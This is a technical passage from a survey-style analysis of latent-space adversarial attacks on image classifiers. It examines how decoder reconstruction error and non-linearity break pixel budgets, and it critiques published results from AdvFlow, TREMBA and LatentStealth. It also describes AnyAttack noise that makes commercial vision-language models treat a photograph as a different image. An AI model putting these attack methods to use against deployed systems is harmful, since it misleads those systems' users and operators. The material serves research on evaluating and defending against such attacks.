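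Restricting an attack to images the generator can produce can also make the budget harder to meet. In the last column of the table, the restricted attack needed an image change almost three times as large on SVHN as an attack free to change any pixel, and about 30 times as large on CIFAR-10. This can happen with a linear decoder too, because it produces only some of the possible images, and the one with the smallest successful change may not be among them.

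### The same step in three norms

An L2 budget fits the Jacobian best. For a short latent step of length r, the largest possible L2 change in the image is about r times the largest singular value of J. If the original image is D(z), the decoder is smooth and no singular value is zero, then for a small enough budget the part of the allowed set around z is convex and close to an ellipsoid. (For a photograph, the reconstruction error shifts this set and may even leave it empty.)

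An L-infinity budget limits the largest change to any pixel value. The Jacobian's singular values limit the L2 length of the whole change, but they do not identify which pixel value can change most. As with the CIFAR-10 budgets earlier, a change of modest L2 length can still be far too large at one pixel. For a very short latent step of L2 length r, the largest possible change to pixel value i is r times the length of row i of the Jacobian, so the attacker has to find the longest row to know the largest possible change at any pixel.

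The pixel with the largest change can also differ from one stage of an attack to another. In the example with the bend, as z rises from 0, the first pixel has the larger total change until z = 1.25, and the second has the larger change after that. An attacker who watched only the first pixel would expect to stay within a budget of 0.03 until z = 1.5, but the second pixel's change passes that limit at z = 1.3.

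Even a very small latent step can exceed an L0 budget, which limits the number of changed pixels. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (2026) describes how the Stable Diffusion autoencoder compresses a 256 by 256 colour image into a 32 by 32 grid with four values at each position. Each position corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, so changing one latent value generally affects at least 64 pixels, and in practice more, because the decoder's convolutions mix neighbouring positions. The sparse pixel attack of Croce and Hein, in the example given earlier, changed 0.04% of the pixels, which on an image of this size would be about 26 pixels, fewer than half of one patch.

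To change only a few chosen pixels, several latent changes would have to cancel each other everywhere else in the image. This is hard because there are only 4,096 latent values to adjust, while almost all of the image's 196,608 pixel values have to stay exactly the same. Non-linearity is not the cause, since a linear decoder would generally keep that many pixel values fixed only if the code did not change at all. Taking a smaller step doesn't help either, because L0 counts every changed pixel equally, however small the change. Saving the image in 8 bits can erase changes smaller than half a level, but a latent step large enough to survive the rounding can alter much of a patch at once.

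## How large are the pixel changes in practice?

An attack through a decoder can exceed its pixel budget before the attacker has changed the code at all. Encoding and decoding the original image already alters it, and moving the code by δz alters it further. With z = E(x), the total change is

x' − x = [D(z + δz) − D(z)] + [D(z) − x]

The left bracket is the change that the attack makes, and the right bracket is the reconstruction error. They can add up at one pixel and partly cancel at another. Take three pixels and a budget of ε = 0.03:

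| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | |
| Decoded with no attack, D(z) | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.97 | |
| Decoded after the attack, D(z + δz) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | |
| Reconstruction error | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Change made by the attack | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Total change | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The attack's own change just fits the budget, but the reconstruction error alone exceeds it, and the total reaches 0.05. A researcher who compared the attacked image with D(z) instead of x would measure 0.03 and wrongly conclude that the attack was within budget.

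Reconstruction error occurs because the code has too few values to hold the whole image, not because the decoder is non-linear. A linear autoencoder with an equally short code would lose detail too.

### The round trip with no attack

In an ablation of their attack, Shaar and colleagues measured this loss by passing images through the Stable Diffusion v1.5 autoencoder at 256 by 256 pixels without changing the codes. The average PSNR was 25.98 dB, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 12.8 levels out of 255. Any image within an 8/255 budget has a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, so at least some of these images exceeded that budget without any attack.

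Their own budget was 16/255, for which the floor is 24.05 dB, so the average does not prove that any image exceeded it. But few images are likely to have stayed within it. With no value off by more than 16 levels, a root-mean-square error of 12.8 would require more than half of all values to be off by more than 8. Reconstruction errors are rarely that even, because a decoder reproduces a clear sky well and loses detail in hair or grass. If the errors followed a bell curve, about a fifth of all values would be off by more than 16 levels. The images from the complete attack, at 22.26 dB, had only about 2.4 times the squared error of the plain round trip.

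The loss also depends on the image. *CAT* (2025) examines nine methods that perturb pictures to protect them from diffusion models, each with a pixel budget of 16/255. The autoencoder reconstructed the perturbed pictures with significantly larger error than clean ones. Demchenko and colleagues suggest this is because the perturbation moves the picture away from the realistic images that the autoencoder has learned to reproduce. An attacker who perturbs the pixels first and then changes the code may therefore start with a larger error than if they had used the clean photograph.

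Attacks that run part of a diffusion model introduce another source of error. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) encode an image and run the model's denoising process backwards for one or two of its 20 steps. They then change the resulting code, denoise it again and decode it. The backward run exactly reverses the denoising only in the limit of very small steps, so the image can change even if the attacker doesn't modify the code. In *Latent Magic*, Zheng (2023) ran DiffAttack, an earlier attack of this kind, on a photograph with the default settings. The attack turned a vegetable in the middle of the picture into something else and removed a watermark from the background. Zheng attributes both changes to the denoising.

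### Does the round trip fool the classifier by itself?

Reconstruction error can also affect the attack success rate. In the test by Shaar and colleagues, the plain round trip succeeded 10.2% of the time on average across classifiers that the attack had not used, compared with 89.9% for the complete attack.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, ran the same kind of control with a decoder they trained themselves. Decoding the images without an attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three classifiers with defences against pixel attacks, and raised it by about 3 to 6 points in their other tests. The attack brought all of these accuracies below 12%, so the reconstruction error evidently did little to help it.

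Programs that detect AI-generated images react more strongly to the round trip. In *StealthDiffusion*, Zhou, Kuang and colleagues (2024) passed genuine photographs through an ordinary autoencoder and tested four detectors on the results. The detectors classified at least 99.4% of the photographs as genuine before the round trip, but only 78.6% to 92.3% afterwards. This works against an attacker who wants generated images to pass as photographs, because decoding leaves traces that the detectors have learned to recognise.

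### Reducing or removing the reconstruction error

The encoder's code is not always the best starting point. Training minimises the average error over many images, so a search over codes for one particular image x may find one that decodes to an image closer to x. Zheng assumes that a well-trained autoencoder has no such code, since training would have found it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018, *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*) run this kind of search on pictures of letters, adjusting z to minimise the L2 distance between D(z) and the picture. The search takes extra computation for every image, and it cannot reach an image outside the decoder range.

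Improving the autoencoder also reduces the reconstruction error but doesn't remove it. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that training the Stable Diffusion autoencoder further on 100,000 images, some of them perturbed by PGD, raised its PSNR.

**Adding only the difference.** The attacker can cancel the reconstruction error by decoding twice and adding the difference to the original:

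x' = x + D(z + δz) − D(z)

In the three-pixel example, this gives (0.52, 0.79, 1.01). The last value is above the valid range, so the attacker clips it to 1, and the largest change is then 0.02. With δz = 0 the result is exactly x, so the attack starts inside its budget. The extra computation is small because D(z) stays the same throughout the attack.

However, the corrected image is generally outside the decoder's range, so the decoder no longer ensures that it looks natural. Suppose the decoder blurs the outline of a dog and the attack shifts that outline slightly. The difference between the decoded images before and after the attack contains a soft dark band and a soft bright band, which may appear as a faint halo when added to the sharp photograph. The correction also does not shrink the attack's own change, so a latent step that the decoder turns into too large a pixel change still exceeds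 the budget.

**Attacking generated images.** There is no reconstruction error if the original is itself a decoded image, x = D(z₀), and the attacker has kept z₀. Encoding the image again may give a different code and reintroduce the error. Stutz and colleagues built their FONTS dataset this way, using a known function to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. That function then served as an exact decoder. With this approach, however, the attacker cannot start from a given photograph, and results on generated images may not carry over to photographs. Pei and colleagues also attack only machine-made images, but these come from various other generators and have to pass through the encoder, so the reconstruction error remains.

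Zhou and colleagues add a module called Control-VAE to the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, which passes detail from the encoder to the decoder without going through the code. Small trainable layers add the encoder's intermediate results at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the image's resolution to the decoder's intermediate results at the same resolutions. These layers start at zero, so the decoder initially behaves as it did before, and during training they learn to restore what the code has lost. Zhou and colleagues designed the module to remove the traces that identify generated images. With it, the four detectors accepted 89.2% to 97.2% of the genuine photographs after they were encoded and decoded.

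The module probably also helps with the pixel budget. Zhou and colleagues' complete attack averaged PSNRs of 33.3 to 35.1 dB, or a root-mean-square change of 4.5 to 5.5 levels. DiffAttack averaged 26.0 to 26.5 dB on the same images, or about 12 to 13 levels. These figures compare whole attacks, not the effect of the module alone. Zhou and colleagues' averages are above the floor for 8/255, but that doesn't show whether every image stayed within that budget. They are below the 36.1 dB floor for 4/255, the limit for the pixel attack run before encoding.

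The module needs training, and it makes the decoded image depend on the original as well as the code. The same latent step can then change two images differently even if their codes are identical. Neither the module nor its training limits the largest pixel change.

### Normalizing flows reconstruct exactly but still stretch

A normalizing flow is a network in which every layer has an exact inverse, so running it backwards returns the original image. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, used one called Glow. A typical layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

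b' = b·exp(s(a)) + t(a)

where s and t are ordinary neural networks. To undo this, the decoder computes s(a) and t(a) again from the unchanged a, subtracts t(a) from b' and divides by exp(s(a)). It never has to invert s or t, so they can be as complicated as the designer likes. Other layers mix the values so that every part of the image eventually changes.

The reconstruction error is therefore zero, apart from rounding. But the code is as long as the image, with 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 picture, so the attacker loses the advantage of a compact code. Because the decoder can produce any image, including pure noise, only a limit on the latent step can keep the attack close to realistic images.

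Under that limit, latent steps of the same size can still change pixels by different amounts, because decoding divides by exp(s(a)), which varies with a. For example, if a layer has s(a) = −2a and t(a) = 0, decoding multiplies b' by exp(2a), so a latent step of 0.1 changes the pixel by 0.1 where a = 0 and by 0.74 where a = 1.

Yüksel and colleagues measured the average change on CIFAR-10 test images:

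| Method | Limit | Pixel change, L2 | Pixel change, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on pixels | 0.03 per pixel value | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| PGD on pixels | L2 of 2.0 in pixels | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| Random noise on the code | 0.25 per latent value | 4.18 | 0.41 |
| Gradient steps on the code | L2 of 1.0 in the code | 4.61 | 0.44 |

A pixel change of 0.44 is about 112 levels on the 0–255 scale, fourteen times the usual budget of 8/255. There is no reconstruction error, so the step in latent space caused the entire change.

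The last two rows also show how much a step's direction matters. Random noise clipped at 0.25 has a latent L2 length of about 10 over 3,072 values, and decoding shrank it to 4.18. The gradient steps had a latent length of at most 1, and decoding stretched them to 4.61. After only three gradient steps, the attack therefore changed the pixels at least eleven times as much as random noise did per unit of latent length. This supports the earlier argument that an attacker's steps tend to follow the directions the decoder stretches most.

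Yüksel and colleagues wanted varied training images for a classifier, so they had no reason to keep the pixel changes small. A smaller latent limit would have reduced the changes. The measurements date from 2021 and cover one small dataset, so they do not predict the figures for Stable Diffusion, but they show that exact reconstruction is not enough to keep an attack within its budget.

### What published latent attacks do to the pixels

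In their 2018 experiments, Stutz and colleagues limited the change to the latent code but not the change to the pixels. They used small images, including handwritten characters and clothing, and trained a separate autoencoder for each class, with ten latent values per image. The attack could change each latent value by up to 0.3. They also ran ordinary pixel attacks with a budget of 0.3, but that budget isn't comparable to the latent limit because it applies to pixel values.

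The pixel attacks usually changed the images less than the latent attacks, which made changes such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. Erasing a white stroke on a black background changes the affected pixels by most of their range, so it exceeds any usual L-infinity budget. Stutz and colleagues consider the latent limit more meaningful than a pixel limit because changes within it produce realistic variations of the object.

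Xu and colleagues published the pixel changes of individual examples. Their encoder consists of the first layers of a trained classifier, and each channel of its output records how strongly one kind of feature appears across the image. They treat the mean and spread of each channel as the image's style. The attack scales both by limited factors, and a decoder turns the result into an image. They describe the attack as unbounded in pixel space. The last column assumes that the images have the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels:

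| Original image | Largest change, in levels | L2 change | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 121 | 25.92 | 17.0 |
| Espresso | 192 | 24.47 | 16.1 |
| Balloon | 149 | 20.75 | 13.6 |
| Llama | 183 | 28.55 | 18.8 |

The largest changes are 15 to 24 times a budget of 8/255. They are 7 to 12 times the root-mean-square change, so most pixels changed far less than the most-changed pixel. The figures combine the decoder's reconstruction error with the effect of the style change. They come from four pictures chosen as illustrations in a 2021 paper and are not averages.

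In 2023, Zheng attacked latent codes of the Stable Diffusion v2.0 autoencoder and wrote that latent perturbations "hardly" follow an Lp limit (such as L2 or L-infinity). The attack takes 30 gradient steps on the code and limits neither the code nor the pixels. Such an attack can be expected to exceed a pixel budget, so the result does not show that an attack with a limit would have to exceed one.

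A figure caption in *Latent Magic* describes a latent perturbation as almost imperceptible compared with a PGD attack "with" an L-infinity norm of 0.82. The 0.82 probably belongs to the latent image, although the literal reading is that it belongs to the PGD image. The main text says that the latent image in this figure exceeds the normal limit, and Zheng's other PGD attacks stay within 10 or 16 levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.82 is a change of 209 levels, but the caption is too ambiguous to cite this as a measurement.

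Papers on more recent attacks often report similarity instead of the largest pixel change. Pei and colleagues limit the latent change to a radius that starts at 0.05 and grows to at most 0.3, stopping when the attack succeeds. They report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical. Their attack scored 0.7814, close to the 0.7876 of a pixel attack with a budget of 8/255. Their attack fooled the second network on every image, while the pixel attack fooled it on 15.35% of images.

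The latent attack may have exceeded 8/255 despite its similar SSIM. SSIM averages over windows, so a large change in a small area barely lowers it. Pei and colleagues had little reason to control the largest change, because the 2025 contest they won scored each successful image by its SSIM.

*TRAIL* (2025) addresses the question theoretically. It assumes that the decoder is Lipschitz continuous, so differences between latent codes lead to pixel differences with "bounded amplification". This assumption is reasonable over a limited range of codes. But without a value for the Lipschitz constant, we cannot tell whether a given latent step changes the image by 8 levels or 200.

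### Large changes that are hard to see

Pixel changes even larger than 192 levels can be hard to see. In a 224 by 224 pixel image that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the boundary left by one pixel changes one column from black to white. The L-infinity norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, and the PSNR is 23.5 dB, which is below the minimum for an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Few people would notice the difference without the original beside it.

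Edges and texture may also help to hide the changes in Xu and colleagues' examples, which mostly lie on the object itself. They showed people pairs of pictures for three seconds and asked which picture was realistic. On average, 41.9% chose the attacked picture over the original, where 50% would mean that people could not tell them apart. That share fell to 35.8% at the strongest setting. When the decoder had reproduced the picture with no change of style, 47.8% chose the reproduction. People could therefore detect the attack to some degree, though much less than its largest pixel changes would suggest.

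In a direct comparison between the attack of Xu and colleagues and PGD, which keeps to a pixel budget, 60% preferred the PGD images. The attack of Xu and colleagues fooled the classifier more often, in 88% of cases against PGD's 58%.

An image can also stay within its budget and still look altered. Shaar and colleagues asked eight people whether single images were original or modified. The participants judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two pixel-space attacks. They judged 57.0% of DiffAttack's images to be original, although its average PSNR in tests by Zhou and colleagues was too low to fit a budget of 8/255. Attacks in latent space don't always look this natural, since only 19.0% of the images from Shaar and colleagues' own latent attack were judged original. Shaar and colleagues treat these results as a rough indication because they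 had only eight participants.

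## What does it cost to clip the image after decoding?

The simplest way to enforce an L-infinity budget in a decoder attack is to clip the decoded image, as in a pixel attack. The clipped image always stays within the budget, however non-linear the decoder is and however large the reconstruction error was, because the clipping depends only on the decoded image and the original. But clipping removes some of what the attacker wanted from the decoder, and it can also make a good code harder to find.

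### Clipped images leave the decoder range

In the earlier example of a decoder with a bend, D(z) = (0.5 + 0.02z, 0.5 + 0.1·max(0, z − 1)), the original is at z = 0. The code z = 2 changes the two pixels by (0.04, 0.10). Clipping each change to 8/255, or 0.0314, leaves a change of (0.0314, 0.0314), which no code produces. Only z = 1.57 changes the first pixel by 0.0314, and it changes the second by 0.057.

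Clipping can produce an image that the decoder can't, because a decoder with fewer latent values than pixels covers only a thin part of the space of images, and clipping adjusts each pixel separately. This happens even when the decoder is linear. The linear decoder (0.5 + 0.02z, 0.5 + 0.05z) also turns z = 2 into a change of (0.04, 0.10), and clipping moves that image off the decoder's straight line.

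An attacker might try to return to the decoder's range by encoding the clipped image and continuing from the new code. Shaar and colleagues reject this because it "would not preserve the latent structure". In the example, an encoder that picks the code whose image is closest in L2 would map the clipped image to z = 1.32 instead of 2. This code decodes to a change of (0.026, 0.032), which puts the second pixel over budget again by about 3%. With a real autoencoder, the second round trip also adds reconstruction error, which for Stable Diffusion can exceed a budget of 8/255 by itself.

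The clipped image still resembles the original, since no value differs by more than ε, but clipping makes the change less smooth. If a decoder gradually brightens part of the sky, up to four times the budget, clipping turns the brightening into a flat patch with a rim. When almost every change exceeds the budget, clipping sets almost all of them to +ε or −ε. A smooth wave then becomes a square wave, with about 19% of its energy at higher frequencies than the original wave. Shaar and colleagues chose a decoder partly because its changes are smooth, and their attack returns the decoded image unclipped.

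### Clipping during the attack or only at the end

In projected gradient descent, the attacker clips the pixels and computes the next gradient at the clipped image, so a pixel at its limit can still move back. In a decoder attack, the attacker optimises z, and clipping the image doesn't change z. If the attacker maximises the loss of the clipped image, the gradient passes back through the clipping function, which has a slope of 1 inside the interval and 0 outside it, so a clipped pixel contributes nothing to the gradient. In the example, only the first pixel contributes once z exceeds 1.31. Above 1.57, neither pixel contributes, so the search stops.

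Reconstruction error can push pixel values outside the budget before the attack begins, and clipping then blocks their gradients. If the errors from Stable Diffusion's encode-decode round trip followed a bell curve, about half of all values would start more than 8 levels from the original, outside a budget of 8/255. Adding only the difference between two decoded images to the original, as described earlier, avoids this because every pixel starts unchanged.

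The attacker can also compute the gradient as if the clipping were not there. The search then keeps updating z, but some updates leave the image unchanged because every z above 1.57 gives the same clipped image.

Clipping only at the end leaves the gradients intact, but the attack then optimises the unclipped image, which the attacker will not use. Suppose a classifier subtracts the change in the first pixel from the change in the second, and errs when the result exceeds 0.025. Before clipping, the code z = 2 gives 0.06, so the attack succeeds. After clipping, both changes are 0.0314, so the result is zero and the attack fails. The code z = −1.5 would have worked within the budget, because it changes the pixels by (−0.03, 0), which gives 0.03.

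The attacker has to measure the success rate on the clipped images. Clipping probably lowers it most for attacks that exceed the budget by a wide margin. In Xu and colleagues' espresso picture, for instance, the pixel value that changed most moved by 192 levels, and clipping to a budget of 8/255 would keep only 8 of them.

### Rescaling for L2 and keeping k pixels for L0

The projections for the other two norms also work on any decoded image, but they alter it differently. The table shows the result of applying all three projections to the change (0.04, 0.10).

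| Budget | Change after projection | Gradient passed back through the projection |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.0314 | (0.0314, 0.0314) | None from clipped pixels |
| L2, 0.05 | (0.0186, 0.0464) | Some from both pixels, without the part that would only lengthen the change |
| L0, one pixel | (0, 0.10) | Only from the pixel that is kept |

The bent decoder cannot produce any of these three changes from any latent code. For L2, however, non-linearity causes this. If a linear decoder can produce the original image exactly, shrinking the image change by a factor c is the same as shrinking the latent step by c, so the rescaled image stays in the decoder's range.

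L2 rescaling also creates no flat patches or rims, because the new image, (1 − c)·x + c·D(z), is a blend of the original and the decoded image. But it shrinks the attack's change and the reconstruction error by the same factor. Stable Diffusion's average round-trip error, about 12.8 levels, has an L2 length of about 22 in a 256 by 256 colour image. An L2 budget of 5 would reduce a change of that length to less than a quarter of its size, and much of what remained would be reconstruction error.

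For L0, the attacker keeps the k pixels that changed most and resets the rest to their original values. This removes the reconstruction error from the reset pixels, but it also removes nearly all of the attack. With the earlier example's budget, only 26 pixels remain of a change that may cover all 65,536. The set of 26 pixels can also change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes the search erratic.

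### Projection inside a search without gradients

An attacker who does not use gradients cannot have them blocked. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, attack classifiers that they can only query. Their decoder is a normalizing flow, so there is no reconstruction error. The search works as follows:

1. Run the flow backwards on the original image to find its code z.
2. Draw 20 random changes to the code from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ.
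3. Decode the 20 new codes, project each image onto the pixel budget and query the classifier.
4. Shift μ towards the changes that brought the classifier closest to an error.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 10,000 queries, then decode z + μ and project the result.

The search scores each image after projection, so it optimises the image that the attacker will use. It needs no derivative of the flow or the projection. Flat regions remain a problem because codes whose images clip to the same result get the same score.

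With an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AdvFlow fooled an undefended classifier on 99.4% of images, using about 950 queries on average. NATTACK, a similar search without a trained flow, fooled it on every image with an average of about 240 queries. Against three classifiers trained to resist attacks, AdvFlow did slightly better, with success rates of 40% to 41%, compared with 37% to 39% for NATTACK.

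The projected images also kept some of the structure that the trained flow had given them. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested detectors that try to tell attacked images from clean ones, scoring them on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. All of the attacks projected their images. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on the classifier's internal features scored 98.0 against NATTACK, 99.5 against AdvFlow with random weights in the flow, and only 66.9 against AdvFlow with trained weights. AdvFlow's advantage was smaller on SVHN, where one of the three detectors scored slightly higher against it than against NATTACK.

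This structure reduced the success rate on undefended ImageNet classifiers. With the same budget and projection, a trained flow succeeded on 87.5% of images for Inception-v3, and a random one on 97.8%. The gap was about two to three percentage points for two other classifiers. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the lower success rate as a trade-off for making the perturbation resemble the data.

Running the flow on large images took too much computation, so for ImageNet they shrank each photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and searched on the small version. They then enlarged the difference between the decoded and original small images, added it to the full-size photograph and projected the result. This is a form of the difference correction from the previous section, so the full-size photograph keeps its detail.

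### Networks that output the perturbation

A decoder can avoid the problem if it outputs only the perturbation, which the attacker then adds to the original image. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) considered both a network that outputs the attacked image and one that outputs the perturbation. They chose the second because it gives "better control over the perturbation magnitude". *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) uses a generator that outputs the attacked image directly. It also warns that an earlier generator with no limit on its perturbations might produce visible ones.

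When the network G outputs a change, a fixed last operation can enforce an L-infinity budget:

| Operation | Perturbation δ | Behaviour at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | G(z)·min(1, ε/‖G(z)‖∞) | One very large value shrinks all the others |
| Squashing | ε·tanh(G(z)) | The gradient fades as a value approaches ±ε |
| Clipping | G(z), clipped to [−ε, ε] | A clipped value passes no gradient |

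The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so with x' = x + ε·tanh(G(z)), no pixel value can change by more than ε, however non-linear G is. The attacker can therefore use any latent code z without needing a Jacobian or a Lipschitz constant. There is also no reconstruction error, because the sum contains x itself. The attacker still has to clip x' to the range from 0 to 1, but that can only reduce the change.

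Poursaeed and colleagues used rescaling for both L2 and L-infinity budgets. In one experiment, they trained a network to turn a fixed random pattern into a universal perturbation, a single change meant to fool a classifier on most images. With an L-infinity budget of 10 levels, this method changed the classifier's answer on 80% to 84% of ImageNet validation images across three classifiers. An older method that builds the pattern step by step reached 78% to 79%.

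According to *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), such generators usually scale the perturbation, add it to the image, and then clip the result to valid pixel values. *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations* (2024) applies the same rescaling formula even when it adjusts the generator's weights separately for each image. The guarantee still holds because the last operation does not depend on the weights.

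Huang and Zhang (2019), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*, used tanh to squash perturbations in their TREMBA attack. They first trained an encoder and a decoder to produce perturbations that fool a network they had. To attack an unknown network, they searched over the code z by querying it, with no projection at any step. Their ImageNet budget was 0.03125, just under 8/255.

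The experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, allowed changes of up to 0.2. Against one network, TREMBA succeeded on 98.0% of images with an average of 1,064 queries. Searching the pixels from a good starting perturbation succeeded on 98.7% but took 2,113 queries. AutoZOOM, which searches the code of an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct images, succeeded on 93.4% with 5,874 queries. These averages are adjusted upward for lower success rates. The results suggest that much of TREMBA's efficiency comes from training the decoder to attack, so an off-the-shelf image decoder might not give the same benefit.

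More recently, *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) trained a decoder on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. The decoder takes 512 numbers that a fixed encoder produces to describe a target image, and outputs noise for an unrelated photograph. The noise is meant to make a vision-language model respond to the photograph as if it showed the target image. The noise budget is 16/255.

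*VisInject* (2026) applies the published AnyAttack decoder, clips the noise to [−16/255, 16/255], adds it to a photograph and clips the sum to [0, 1]. The same noise fits the budget on any photograph because the first clipping step does not depend on the photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on commercial models, with 100 target images. They asked the models how relevant the target's caption was to the attacked photograph. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered "highly" or "partially" relevant for 31% and GPT-4o mini for 38%, compared with 5% and 28% for the best earlier attack on each. "Partially relevant" is a loose standard, and newer models have since replaced both models. Still, the results show that an attack can use a non-linear decoder, stay within a strict pixel limit and have some effect.

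These networks have drawbacks of their own, including saturation. When G outputs 3 for some value, tanh(3) is 0.995 and the slope is 1% of the slope at zero, so further changes to the code barely move that pixel. Training tends to push values towards this region. With an L-infinity budget, the universal perturbations of Poursaeed and colleagues used the maximum permitted change at each pixel. Pixel attacks also end with many values at their limits, but the attacker can reverse a value with a few steps of fixed size.

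The second drawback is that nothing makes x' look natural beyond its closeness to x. Unlike an image decoder, which is trained to generate photographs, a perturbation network is trained to fool a model. Under an L2 budget, one of the patterns Poursaeed and colleagues found contained a bird-like shape in a corner, which they interpret as a way to fool the classifier on as many images as possible. The attacker also has to train the perturbation network, whereas image decoders are available ready-made.

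G can be just as non-linear as an image decoder, so non-linearity alone does not make a pixel budget hard to enforce. The difficulty belongs to decoders that output whole images, because the change D(z) − x then depends on how the decoder redraws every part of the original. An attacker can convert such a decoder into one with a built-in limit:

x' = x + ε·tanh((D(z) − x)/ε)

This leaves very small changes almost unchanged and shrinks large ones to below ε. In the example with the bend, (0.04, 0.10) becomes (0.027, 0.031). It is a smoother form of clipping and has the same drawback, that D cannot produce the result from any code.

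### Starting from a decoded change and continuing in pixels

Another option is to use the image decoder only once. *LatentStealth* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) attacks programs that estimate a person's three-dimensional pose, hands and face from a photograph. It encodes the photograph with a version of the Stable Diffusion autoencoder, adds Gaussian noise of size η = 0.05 to the code and decodes the result. The difference between the decoded image and the original is the starting perturbation. Three gradient steps then improve this perturbation directly in pixel space, under a stated L-infinity limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels. These steps are an ordinary pixel attack, so clipping after each one would enforce the limit without blocking any gradient.

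Leaving the decoder out of the loop also saves memory. The table compares the attack with a variant that updates the latent code at every step. The error is the average distance between estimated and true points on the body surface.

| Target model | Memory: pixel updates | Memory: latent updates | Error: clean image | Error: pixel updates | Error: latent updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMPLer-X-H (largest) | 12.83 GB | at least 45 GB | 41.2 mm | 88.6 mm | not reported |
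| SMPLer-X-L | 8.25 GB | 43.79 GB | 43.3 mm | 91.5 mm | 47.7 mm |
| SMPLer-X-B | 8.32 GB | 43.63 GB | 50.8 mm | 107.0 mm | 47.7 mm |
| SMPLer-X-S | 7.47 GB | 43.33 GB | 57.2 mm | 98.2 mm | 60.3 mm |

Li and colleagues attribute the memory use to the decoder's Jacobian. Standard software computes the gradient without building that matrix, but it must store the decoder's intermediate results, which takes a lot of memory for large images. The latent result for SMPLer-X-B is probably a copying error, because all eight error measures in that row are identical to those for SMPLer-X-L and would mean that the attack improved the model's estimates.

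Starting from the decoded image seems to help the attack. The error on the largest model rose to 88.6 mm with the decoded start, compared with 63.4 mm when Li and colleagues started from random pixel noise. They do not report the size of the pixel changes for the random-noise variant, so part of the gap may come from a larger starting perturbation.

#### The first-order bound

Li and colleagues use the Jacobian to argue that the starting perturbation is small. Writing n for the Gaussian noise, they approximate the pixel change as

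D(z + ηn) − x ≈ ηJn

and conclude that it is at most η·‖J‖₂·‖n‖₂, where ‖J‖₂ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian. This requires D(z) = x, which is not true of an autoencoder. The full expression is

D(z + ηn) − x = [D(z) − x] + ηJn + R

where the bracket is the reconstruction error and R is the Taylor remainder. Dolatabadi and colleagues use the same approximation for AdvFlow, but with a flow the bracket really is zero.

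The size of the noise is also a problem. Gaussian noise with d values has an L2 length near √d, so η = 0.05 gives a latent step of length about 0.05√d rather than 0.05. The L2 change and PSNR that Li and colleagues report are consistent with a colour image of 512 by 384 pixels, whose code has 64 × 48 × 4 = 12,288 values. The step length is then about 0.05 × 111, or 5.5. The limit on the remainder grows with the square of the step length, so it is about 12,000 times as large as for a step of length 0.05.

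The decoded noise may still be faint, because each latent value moves only a little and random noise mostly misses the directions that the decoder stretches most. But the bound does not establish this. Without a value for ‖J‖₂, it gives no numerical limit on the pixel change, and even with one, it would limit the L2 change rather than the largest change to any pixel.

#### The reported pixel change

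LatentStealth's reported L-infinity change is 0.01, or about 2.5 levels, with a PSNR of 47.15 dB. These figures are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. The starting perturbation contains the whole reconstruction error, so an L-infinity change of 0.01 would require the autoencoder to reproduce nearly 590,000 values to within a few levels. The plain Stable Diffusion round trip that Shaar and colleagues measured had about 130 times the squared error implied by 47.15 dB. Li and colleagues used a fine-tuned autoencoder and different photographs, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

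The three updates could not have removed the error either, because the term in the attack's objective that discourages pixel changes is averaged over the whole image. Its gradient at any one pixel value is therefore only about a hundred-thousandth of the change at that value.

The published algorithm has no clipping step, although the experimental settings mention the limit of 0.05. If Li and colleagues clipped to 0.05, some values would almost certainly have ended at the limit, and the reported maximum would be close to 0.05, not 0.01. Without clipping, it would probably be even higher. They may have reported 0.01 because they compared the attacked image with a decoded version of the photograph instead of the original. That could also explain why they report 40.7 dB for DiffAttack, which passes images through an autoencoder too, while Zhou and colleagues measured 26.0 to 26.5 dB on other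 images.

The comparison with pixel attacks is also uneven, because the same table lists an L-infinity change of 0.10 for both PGD and the fast gradient sign method, twice the limit stated for LatentStealth.

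## Can a penalty keep the decoded image within the budget?

Clipping changes the image after the decoder has produced it. With a penalty, the attacker instead steers the search for the latent code, by adding a term to the objective that grows as the decoded image goes further over budget. The attacker then lets z move freely to minimise

−loss(D(z)) + λ·excess(z)

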